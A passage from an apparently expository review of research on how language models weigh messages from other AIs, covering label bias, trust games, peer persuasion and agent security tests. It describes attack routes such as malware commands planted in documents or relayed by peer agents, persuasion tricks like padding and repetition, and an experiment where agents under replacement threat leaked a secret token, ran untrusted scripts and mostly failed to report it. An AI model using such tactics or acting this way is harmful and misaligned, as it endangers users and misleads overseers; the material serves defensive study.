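Much of this disagreement probably arises because the evaluators had to judge different things. The evidence for a fallacy is in the comment itself, whereas trustworthiness depends partly on who is speaking, and literary style has no fixed standard. A defender agent can mostly ignore the author when it checks code against a list of known vulnerabilities, but it has to weigh the source when a message claims that a manager has already approved a transfer, because the text alone can't show whether the claim is true.

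### "Your own" and "another language model"

Most messages between agents have no human author, so whether the other AI is a copy of the defender may matter more than whether the author is human. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested this on ten models, most of them released in 2026. To remove writing style, each model picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences, and the models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the eight judges that used the scale to distinguish between selections showed no overall self-preference after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

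Self-preference returned when the researchers labeled the selections. They told the judges that each one was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and these labels were true half the time. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and it made no difference who had actually made the selection. Compared with the earlier blind ratings, eight of the ten judges gave lower scores to selections labeled as another model's. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

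The effect was weaker and less uniform when the models rated research proposals. Under the "own" label, overall scores rose by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while feasibility scores fell by 0.1. Neither test included a human label, so the results can't show whether the judges would rate text labeled "another language model" above or below text labeled as a person's. The results do count against the idea that AIs generally favor one another, since most of the judges gave text a lower score just because the label attributed it to another model.

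A model's choices can also depend on which AI the label names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude vote for the best of three blog posts, one by each model. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they had no labels, 11% when they were labelled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labelled as Claude's. These figures are rough because the study used only ten blog titles, but the differences are too large to assume that all AI labels have the same effect.

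### Preferences that follow an assigned identity

Other models favoured whatever they took for their own, but Gemini marked itself down, perhaps because it did not know which name was its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found by chance that a model may not know its own name. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to match each word to a name. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched good words to its own name and bad words to its rival's for 90% of the words when the rival was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini.

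When the researchers accessed GPT-4o through the API, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, no different from chance. The website adds a hidden instruction telling the model it is ChatGPT, and the API does not. Without that instruction, GPT-4o would readily say it was Claude 2.0, and so would Gemini 2.0 Flash. The lack of a stated identity might also explain why Gemini gave its own blog posts few votes.

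Lehr and colleagues then assigned identities to the models. When a single line identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, its preference for ChatGPT returned, at 91% against Claude and 94% against Gemini. When the line named the rival instead, GPT-4o favored the rival almost every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also followed its assigned identity, though it was roughly neutral between ChatGPT and Gemini when it was assigned ChatGPT's. The preference even transferred to "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up.

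The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for ChatGPT, and often produced one for the other model, which is evidence against the effect being mere exposure to a name. To test whether the effect was role-play, the researchers told the models to be neutral and unbiased. This changed nothing for Gemini and weakened the effect only slightly in GPT-4o. The result is weaker evidence against role-play than they suggest, because a model can play a biased character who has promised to be fair. In another test, they replaced the names with words such as "me" and "them". Both models preferred "me" without any assigned identity, so the earlier null result probably occurred because the models did not connect "me" with a name.

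Word association is a long way from a decision, so Lehr and colleagues also had the models advise on a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot, using seven-point scales. The candidate praised one AI model and was dismissive of another. When GPT-4o believed it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it believed it was Gemini, the order reversed, at 5.05 and 5.12. The security proposal was for software that ran on one of the two models:

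| GPT-4o's assigned identity | Rating of software built on GPT | Rating of software built on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |

In 20 of 24 such tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences in ratings were small relative to the scale, but the models used such a narrow range of scores that the matching option scored higher about 66% of the time. Asking the models to be neutral lowered this to 65%. The instruction in the CV experiment by Xu and colleagues had a much larger effect, perhaps because it told the models specifically to ignore authorship rather than to be fair in general.

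A hostile agent could get its text labeled "own" by claiming to be another copy of the defender's model, or by planting the text where the defender expects to find its own notes. It is unclear how much this would help the attacker, because the model in these tests rated a security product and did not have to respond to a request, and a shift of a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale rarely turns a refusal into an approval.

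### Money sent to people and to agents

Unlike a rating task, a trust game gives the model something to lose, though the money is hypothetical. The player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner may return some of it or none, so the amount sent measures trust. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, ran the game with models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Most of them sent more to a partner described as human than to one described as an AI agent. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent $0.40 more than its usual amount to a human and $0.84 less to an agent.

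Xie and colleagues also added the instruction "you need to trust the other player" or "you must not trust the other player". Only a few models, including GPT-4, responded to both as intended, but most sent less when told not to trust. The researchers saw a risk that malicious actors could use this to undermine trust between agents. The asymmetry helps a defender facing a persuasive stranger, because its developers want to lower its trust and the attacker wants to raise it. The experiment didn't measure how well warnings about hostile senders work in security tests.

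These models are now several generations old, so their preference for humans is best read as a finding about older models. They were also playing characters, each with one of 53 invented human biographies that gave a name, an age and a job, so the results may reflect the models' predictions of how people would treat a machine.

In October 2026, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used the same game to test copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B trained on invented articles and reports. These texts portrayed the users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative. The partner in the game was a person, a regular user of AI assistants or an AI agent. Copies trained on the exploitative portrayal sent less to people and to AI-assistant users than copies trained on the helpful one, and the gap was smaller when the partner was an AI agent.

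Labels mattered even when the partner had a good record. After reading about ten exchanges in which the partner had been generous, the copies trained on the exploitative portrayal sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to an AI-assistant user. The other copies sent about $8.60 to both. So how much a model trusts a kind of partner depends partly on the text about that kind it was trained on. In related tests, beliefs shifted even when the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text. A label effect measured in 2024 may therefore be out of date for newer models trained on a lot of text about AI agents, whether flattering or not.

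A partner's bad record could also outweigh the training. After a person had returned little in three exchanges, both sets of copies sent them nothing.

In a related game, the effect of a label depended on the player's instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models contribute points to a shared pot that grew by 60% before the two players split it. They told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. When they told GPT-4o to put collective welfare first, it contributed about two points less per round, out of ten, when paired with a supposed copy of itself than with another AI agent. When they told it to maximise its own payoff, it contributed one to three points more with the supposed copy. This increase disappeared once the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for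 reasons, so it can't be a fixed trait of the model.

### Liking the style and distrusting the label

A model can prefer AI prose and still mark down an AI label, because the two effects respond to different parts of the input. The second literary experiment shows them side by side. Without labels, the 14 models chose the AI passages 54.5% of the time, which is odds of about 1.2 to 1. Swapping the labels multiplied the odds by 2.89. If the AI label hurts as much as the human label helps, each labelled condition differs from the blind one by a factor of √2.89, or 1.7:

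odds of choosing the AI text = odds from style × factor from the labels

| Labels | Calculation | Predicted choice of AI text | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 1.2 ÷ 1.7 = 0.71 | 41% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04 | 67% | 65.7% |

The formula is crude, but its results are within about 1.5 points of the real figures. Here the style effect is small and the label effect outweighs it, so the models prefer AI text only when they don't know that an AI wrote it.

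A stronger style effect could outweigh the label's effect. Dividing the 8-to-1 odds for GPT-4's product descriptions by 1.7 still leaves a preference of 83%, and the larger label effect from the first literary experiment would leave 80%. Both figures are only projections, but they would be easy to test.

The preference for AI prose and the preference for text labelled as human probably have different origins. Models may prefer AI prose because it is familiar. *The human-authorship halo* proposes that they favour the human label because they have read a great deal of criticism of AI writing, and because training on human feedback teaches them to treat human judgement as the standard. Neither explanation has direct proof. People showed both preferences in a study of health information by Sun, Ma and colleagues. They trusted AI-written texts more than human-written ones, but also trusted texts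 with a human label more than texts with an AI label.

### Hiding or declaring that the sender is an AI

If these effects carry over to hostile messages, an AI attacker would do best to pass as a person, because it would benefit from the human label and keep any advantage its style gives. In the second literary experiment, models chose AI passages 65.7% of the time when the passages were presented as human and 39.9% when they were presented as AI. Models may struggle to detect the disguise, since Żatuchin's review found that they have no consistent ability to recognise even their own text. Claiming to be an expert could make the attacker more persuasive still. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reviews earlier work in which models ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model and unknown.

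An attacker might still benefit from declaring itself an AI if it claims to be the defender's own model, or if the defender treats other agents as colleagues. It is unclear whether this would help attackers more generally, because models were more lenient with apparent AIs in the experiments by El Yagoubi and colleagues but stricter with them in those by Martorell and colleagues.

A blind bias score could therefore predict, at best, how a defender responds to an AI that hides what it is. If the AI declares itself, a security team would also need to know how that defender responds to the label. The label's effect varied widely between models in the literary experiment and was far stronger in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama 4 Maverick.

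A system could prevent the disguise by attaching a verified "AI" label to every message from an agent, but honest agents would carry the label too. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound requests and 10% of hostile ones, and the label divides the odds of approval by 1.7 in both cases. The reviewer would then approve 84% of sound requests and 6% of hostile ones. It would be stricter with both but no better at telling them apart. A verified record of which agent sent the message, and for whom that agent works, could help the reviewer distinguish them.

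## Experiments in which one model argues with another

A reviewing agent can prefer a message's wording, or rate the message lower because of its label, and still make the same decision. People do this too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found language models more convincing than human advisers, but neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. To test whether a model's preferences affect its decisions, researchers have to let one model argue with another and see whether the second changes its answer.

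### Measuring a changed mind

A model's answer can change without persuasion, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model calls a sentence sarcastic in 70% of runs and literal in 30%. If researchers ask it twice with no argument in between, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Researchers who ask only once before an argument and once after could count all such changes as persuasion.

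The remedy is to ask many times in both conditions and subtract:

shift = share of runs giving the persuader's answer after the argument − share giving it before

If the same model calls the sentence literal in 90% of runs after reading an argument for that answer, the shift is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

### Which models yield to a dissenting peer

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models judged whether remarks were sarcastic and whether statements were positive or negative, and answered yes-or-no questions that need common sense. Two models first answered separately, each with a short explanation. Where they disagreed, the listener saw both answers and explanations, then answered again. The researchers ran both rounds ten times per item and scored the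 shifts from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the listener always switched).

Most shifts were above 0.5. These are the averages for the largest model from each company when the peer was a different model:

| Listener | Sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
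| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Confidence was a poor guide to which models yielded. When Gemma worked alone on the sarcasm task, its label for nearly every text stayed the same across all ten runs, yet it yielded most. OpenAI's model gave mixed labels to 58% of those texts and yielded least. Across the three tasks, models that were more consistent alone tended to yield more (a Spearman correlation of 0.61), but with only four models this is only suggestive. Gemma's consistency may have come from a tendency to favor one label rather than from knowledge, because it gave about 92% of the texts the same label when the correct split was close to even.

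Model size did not reliably predict the outcome either. When a small and a large version of the same model disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama were at least as persuasive as the large ones, though the small Qwen was not. The outcome depended more on the listener than on the speaker, with average scores varying about twice as much between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between speakers (0.10).

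This casts doubt on forecasts based on tests of single models, such as a bias score. A model's confidence in an answer would seem much more relevant to whether it will give up that answer than its preference among product descriptions, yet in this experiment even confidence predicted in the wrong direction. The outcome also depended on how the models were paired. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b shifted Llama by 0.58, but Llama shifted gpt-oss-20b by only 0.11.

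The outcome depends heavily on the listener, and Gemma yielded most and Llama second most on all three tasks, so a persuasion test on one task gives some idea of how a model will respond on another. The scores of gpt-oss-20b show that such predictions are rough. Nothing in the experiment links a listener's score to its preference for AI-written prose.

The study also hints at self-preference. In eight of the twelve combinations of listener and task, the listener yielded more to a copy of itself than to other models. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b shifted by 0.67 for a copy and by 0.14 for the others. But a model disagrees with its copy only on texts where it wavers between the two answers, so the copies argued about the items on which the listener was least settled. This could explain the difference without any favouritism.

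Yielding sometimes improved accuracy, most of all on sarcasm, the hardest task, but it generally reduced accuracy on sentiment. These listeners had no rule to uphold and no reason to suspect the peer, and the researchers had asked them to reconsider.

### Reasoning, length and repetition

A defender usually has grounds for its first decision. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this situation. The listener first answered multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, and a persuader then argued for a wrong answer. The study also tested contested claims that have no correct answer, and listeners gave in more easily on those. Several of the seven models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

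Reasoning helped both persuaders and listeners. On the knowledge questions, persuaders succeeded about 21 percentage points more often when they included their reasoning in the message. Listeners that reasoned before answering adopted the wrong answer less often, by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its reasoning private and by 10.4 points when the persuader shared it.

To learn why shared reasoning was so persuasive, the researchers replaced it with other material:

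| Added to the persuader's argument | Listeners adopting the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Reasoning added 19.5 points and padding added 16, while repetition added more than either. Content still mattered, because substituting another model's reasoning, which could contradict the persuader's conclusion, made the message less persuasive than giving no reasoning.

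The rates include answers that would have changed without any message, so the differences between rows are more informative than the individual rates. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the letters, the rates changed but the pattern across models stayed the same.

In this experiment, models that were weaker at mathematics yielded more, which seems to conflict with the finding that size hardly mattered. The difference may come from the tasks. A stronger model is more likely to know the answer to an exam question, but knowledge helps less in judging whether a short remark is sarcastic. A defender that checks code against a list of vulnerabilities has a task like the exam question, while one that judges whether a colleague's excuse sounds plausible has a task like detecting sarcasm.

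Even a newer model can recognise that a claim is false and later be persuaded of it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 95% of the false claims in the hardest group when it saw no evidence. This fell to 39% after one round of fabricated evidence and 25% after five. The evidence consisted of false information about the world, which could mislead any careful reader, human or AI.

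### Shifts that listeners do not state

In these short exchanges the listener had to give an answer, so a change was easy to see. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examined longer contact, in which agents could shift without saying so. The researchers placed copies of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. In some runs one agent was assigned to promote a policy statement for ten rounds, and in others a second agent opposed it. The study included 4,400 runs across 55 statements and five networks.

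After every round, each listener answered a seven-point question about the statement. Instead of recording only the chosen option, the researchers used the probability p that the model gave to each option k:

belief = Σ pₖ × (k − 1) / 6

The result runs from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). A listener that splits its probability equally between the fourth option, which is neutral, and the fifth scores 0.5 × 3/6 + 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.58. If it then puts all its probability on the fifth, it scores 0.67. The measure can therefore register a change too small to alter which option the listener would pick.

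With a single persuader, 53% of GPT-4o listeners moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's view and ended on its side. With two opposing persuaders, average beliefs finished close to the view the model held without any network. A model's prior view thus seems to matter most when the model hears both sides, an advantage that a defender alone with an attacker lacks.

The listeners' posts revealed little of this movement. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal, and 12.4% stated a softening. By the second or third round, however, 94% used a persuasion technique that a persuader had already used. Someone supervising such agents by reading their messages would miss many of the shifts.

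It is less certain that the probe measured belief. The researchers assigned each listener's starting stance according to its place in the network, then included its latest measured stance in its instructions. A shift in one round could therefore carry over into the next because the prompt repeated it. The link between seeing a persuader's posts and shifting stance is also a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the posts at random.

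Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, assigned identities more openly. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B play 3,309 people from a US survey, giving it each person's age, religion, politics and other traits. In 30-turn conversations, another copy of the model tried to make the target's beliefs more extreme. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally, so the researchers could subtract the effect of merely talking about it.

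The targets came to rate the belief as more important, offered more money and time for it, and expressed more support for violence on its behalf. The effect was larger for beliefs the target already cared about than for trivial ones, such as a preference for mountains over beaches. Two other open models gave similar results.

However, the targets were playing human characters, and a character's promise of money is weak evidence that the model changed its belief. Some targets broke character and replied that an AI has no feelings, time or money. Rewording the question about going to war also changed the result. A security agent that acts as itself and has rules to follow might respond quite differently.

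Arguments that reinforce an existing belief may still have an advantage with such an agent. If so, an attacker would do better to present a forbidden request as a way of upholding the defender's rules than to argue against them. Seckin and colleagues did not test such requests.

### The same argument from a person and from an AI

The persuader in all these exchanges was an AI, so they don't show whether a human-written argument would have worked as well. The experiment most relevant to AI-AI bias would give a model the same argument in two versions, one written by a person and one by a language model, and compare how often each version changed the model's answer. A search of research preprints found no such study. For human listeners, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing human and AI persuaders and found no consistent difference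 between the two.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by an AI. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) paired Wikipedia passages with AI-written ones of about equal length that gave conflicting answers. On one set of questions where only the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-4 answered 18% correctly, though it had answered all of them correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone. The models still preferred the AI passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training, so agreement with existing beliefs can't fully explain the preference.

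But the two passages differed in their claims as well as their authorship. The AI passages were also more similar to the question, and the Wikipedia passages were excerpts that could break off before the point was complete. Both features contributed to the preference. A human attacker could also write a complete passage that closely follows the question.

Ratings of whole speeches have a similar weakness. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) found that five model judges all scored debate speeches by GPT-4.1 above speeches by expert human debaters. The judges included models from other companies, so self-preference cannot explain the whole result. Nor did the judges favour machine text in general, since strong judges scored speeches by the much older GPT-2 far lower than human raters did. But the judges rated the quality of a speech, not whether it had changed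 their view, and the human and AI speeches made different arguments.

No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the human baseline needed to identify AI-AI bias is missing. The baseline matters because people may like AI arguments too. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers preferred AI-generated arguments to human-written ones that had already changed somebody's opinion. A model with the same preference might simply be picking the better arguments.

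In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) vary the quality of the arguments that two opposing advocates put to a model judge, but models wrote all the arguments, so the study can't compare human and AI authors. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) uses both human-written and AI-written texts, but tests whether models can detect the persuasion rather than whether it works on them.

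In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used only human arguments. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the person who wrote a post on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The models judged whether a reply had changed their mind, and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of the real posters. The models' agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

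The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Both groups were swayed by long replies and links, but people responded to replies that brought in something new, while models favoured replies that kept close to the original post's vocabulary. The models seem to share a taste in arguments, like the one Żatuchin found in their choices between products. If AI-written replies have more of the features that models favour, they should persuade models better than human replies do, but this study included no AI-written replies to test that.

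### Shared cause or deference

AI-AI bias and yielding to AI persuaders may share a cause, such as a preference for familiar prose. If so, an AI-written argument should persuade models more often than a human-written one with the same content, especially models with a strong bias. Alternatively, models may tend to yield to anyone who disagrees with them, whatever the style. In that case, a person who raised the same objection as an AI attacker would succeed as often.

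Some models give way with very little reason. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the explanations and showed only the two answers, Llama's shift towards Qwen's answer on sarcasm fell only from 0.53 to 0.45, so most of the shift required no argument and hardly any prose. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an AI referee. After a confident rebuttal with no new evidence, the referee raised its scores for 81% of the papers and lowered none.

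Models do not always defer, though. Qwen shifted by only 0.13 towards Llama's answer when it could see its own explanation. It shifted by 0.53 when no explanations were shown, and by 0.76 when the researchers hid its earlier answer altogether. In many exchanges, Qwen also became more committed to its first answer.

The supposed source of an answer also affects how often models follow it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the supposed answers of experts, friends or other language models, but no arguments. When nine sources all gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed experts 36.5% of the time and other language models 16%. With no advice, they got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong, so nine mistaken AIs raised the error rate by only about five points. Friends had roughly the same effect as other models.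 An objection from an AI thus had little effect when the answer was in the text, and much more when Llama had to guess about sarcasm.

In another variation, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of Llama and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw its own reasoning as the peer's and the peer's as its own. Both models still gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written, which is the best evidence that the writing itself matters. If they had simply deferred to a dissenter, they would have followed whichever text was labelled as the peer's. But gpt-oss-20b's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama's only seven, and Llama often gave an answer without supporting it. The models may have favoured gpt-oss-20b's text because its style was more familiar, its arguments were better or it was just longer.

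Length is a plausible link between AI-AI bias and giving in to adversarial AI persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models wrote much longer messages to human listeners than paid human persuaders did. If that holds when the listener is a model, an AI attacker would benefit from the length bias by default. But a human attacker could get the same benefit by padding a message, so the weakness would not be specific to AI authors.

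Familiar prose explains the evidence less well. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, adding random tokens to a message raised the success rate by 15 points. Random tokens are about the least predictable text there is, so they should have made the message less persuasive if predictability persuades. There may also be no single persuasive style. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) reports that formal, objective writing misled models more on tasks that required matching facts, while narrative, subjective writing misled them more on tasks that required reasoning.

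On present evidence, models' tendencies to defer to objections and favor longer arguments explain more of why they give in than a preference for AI-written prose does. That preference could still add to the effect, since no experiment has changed only whether a human or an AI wrote the argument while keeping its content, its length and whether it disagrees with the model the same.

Even if a writing style made a message more believable, it might do little to help an attacker who needs the model to act on the message. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote fraudulent notices to add typical signs of phishing, such as spelling errors and urgent wording, while keeping every claim and requested action. This lowered the notices' credibility ratings by 0.97 points but reduced harmful actions by only about five percentage points. Adding one sentence that allowed the tested model to decline reduced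 harmful actions by 33 points, though the model also carried out fewer legitimate requests.

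## Security tests in which another agent makes the request

An agent can doubt a message and still act on it, so security tests record what the agent does, such as running a malicious program or giving away a secret. In several recent tests, the request or example came from other AI agents, and the agents under test often took the harmful action. To know whether they did so because the sender was an AI, we would need to know how often they do the same when the sender is a person.

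### Three routes to the same harmful act

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on their host computer. The models were current in July 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers built each model into an agent that could run commands and delivered the same harmful program by three routes.

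On the direct route, the attacker's command arrived in the user's own message. On the document route, an innocent user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked for the answer in a collection of documents where the attacker had hidden the command. On the peer route, one agent read the doctored document and passed the command to a second agent, whose job was to carry out other agents' requests and return the results.

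The researchers tried six versions of the attack on each route, with up to three runs of each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. Their appendix also records which versions worked on which models:

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Versions that worked, across all models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Doctored document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
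| Request from a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The middle column, which holds the figures in the paper's abstract, counts a model as vulnerable if it failed at least once in 18 runs, so a result of 100% does not mean that the agents obeyed every time. If the runs were independent, a model that refused 85% of attempts would still have a 95% chance of counting as vulnerable (1 − 0.85¹⁸). Only one of the six versions worked on every model by the peer route. The last column is more informative, but it still counts a version as working after one success in three runs, so the success rate per attempt was probably lower.

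By that count, the peer route beat the direct route by about seven points. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Direct versions that worked (of 6) | Document versions | Peer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

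Across all 18 models, the peer route worked better than the direct one on six, worse on five and equally well on seven. The models that had best resisted direct attacks showed the largest increases in successful attacks when the request came through a peer. This is partly because a model that fell to all six direct versions could not do worse. Llama 4, however, recognised and refused every direct version but ran the malware for four of the six that came through a peer. A team that tested it only with messages from users would have badly overestimated its safety.

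### Trust in an AI or obedience to a role

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply laxer rules to them than to people. But the peer route differed from the direct one in the agent's instructions and the wording of the request, as well as the sender.

The researchers kept the system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions, minimal to learn how much security the models had without help. Each prompt introduced the agent as a technical assistant and instructed it to work "efficiently and securely". On the direct route, the prompt added that user requests could contain commands. On the peer route, it included the line "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." An agent with that instruction has good reason to treat a command from another agent as its assigned work. The prompts did not warn the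 agent that the other agent might be compromised, and they did not give it the job of screening requests, which a defender agent has.

The direct and document attacks also surrounded the command with pushy text demanding that the agent run it at once, while the peer agent passed on only the command. Lupinacci and colleagues take this as a sign of how deeply agents trust their peers, since the receiving agent needed no trickery. But pushy text can also make an attack easier to recognize. Some models that refused the direct version may have been reacting to its tone, and the researchers didn't test whether those models would have run the bare command if a user had sent it.

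The tests also didn't include a person in the delegating role. In the missing condition, the same agent would be told that staff engineers invoke it and would then receive the same bare command from one of them. Without that result, it is impossible to compute the AI-sender excess or to distinguish trust in AIs from obedience to whoever holds the role. Even with a human comparison, the 100% figure would be a poor starting point, because the rate for AI senders is already at its maximum and the excess could only be zero or positive. With the finer count of 81%, the excess could be anywhere from about −19 to +81 points.

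A follow-up experiment provides evidence against the explanation that models simply trust other agents more than users. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a single tool for checking network connections instead of full access to the computer. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three models, but the peer attack failed because the receiving agent extracted the network address that the tool needed and ignored the rest of the message. When the researchers supplied a more flexible tool, the peer attack worked again. If greater trust in other agents were the whole explanation, the peer attack should have stayed the most effective one whatever the tool.

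Lupinacci and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits this pattern better: agents treat having a tool as permission to use it. The receiving agent behaved much like a tool itself. Anthropic observes from its own work on groups of agents that they cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Despite its name, the "peer" in the malware experiment was closer to a dispatcher. A hostile agent that approached a defender as a stranger would lack that advantage.

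### Help in exchange for a secret

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran a newer test with nine AI coding agents at an internal hackathon. According to 24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the agents were told to repair a faulty pricing service and keep an access token (a string that works like a password) confidential. They could get the solution from 24 other bots on a forum, but only after handing over the token and running an installation script that they had no reason to trust.

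| Forum | Trials | Agent posted the token | Agent ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help forum | 43 | 2% | 0% |
| Forum where agents made help conditional | 181 | 15% | 24% |

The 2% reflects a single leak, so the true rate on the ordinary forum could plausibly be as high as 12%. The result for the script is clearer, because no agent ran one on the ordinary forum and about a quarter did on the other forum.

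The 13-point difference in leaks can't be attributed to dealing with AIs, because the two forums differed in the terms of the help as well as in who offered it. On one forum, an agent could get an answer without giving anything in return, while on the other, refusing to hand over the token meant going without a solution that was known to exist. A person who offered the same solution in exchange for the token might have obtained it just as often. AE Studio tested no such person, so these results don't yield an AI-sender excess either. Testing a forum of bots that asked for the token and offered nothing in return would have been as useful as testing a person, since it would show how much of the effect came from the bargain.

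In another part of the experiment, the researchers told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those that received no threat. The forum and its members were the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference came from the pressure to finish the task. In *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, Udinmwen (2026) highlighted this result and the poor performance of cheap coding models.

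The choice of model mattered far more than either change. DeepSeek V4 Flash posted the token in 68% of its trials, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never did so in 50 trials, though its true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. 24 Канал adds that DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, both cheaper than many leading models, accounted for a large share of the leaks. At least one recent model can therefore turn down this bargain reliably, and it would be misleading to say that AI agents in general either give in to other agents or resist them.

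The agents' reports to their users were incomplete. Across the whole experiment, 43 agents gave away the token, and only eight of them mentioned it unprompted. Agents ran a script in 117 cases. They volunteered this in 15 cases but admitted it in 109 when asked, so they could evidently describe what they had done. These results fit the explanation that agents gave up the token to complete the task at least as well as the explanation that persuasive writing changed their beliefs. They also suggest a simple precaution, since a direct question at the end of a task uncovered most of the script runs.

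### Leaks that nobody requested

An agent may also reveal secrets because others around it are doing so. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a discussion site modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each of the 2,533 agents ran on GPT-5 or one of its two smaller versions and had a private profile of an invented person, with about 97 details such as health problems, debts and employment history. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies in 124 communities. Another model then checked each one for details from its author's profile.

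About 1.8% of the texts leaked something. The next reply in a thread leaked 12.8% of the time after a reply that leaked, and 1.6% of the time after one that didn't. Priyanshu and colleagues call this eightfold difference social contagion.

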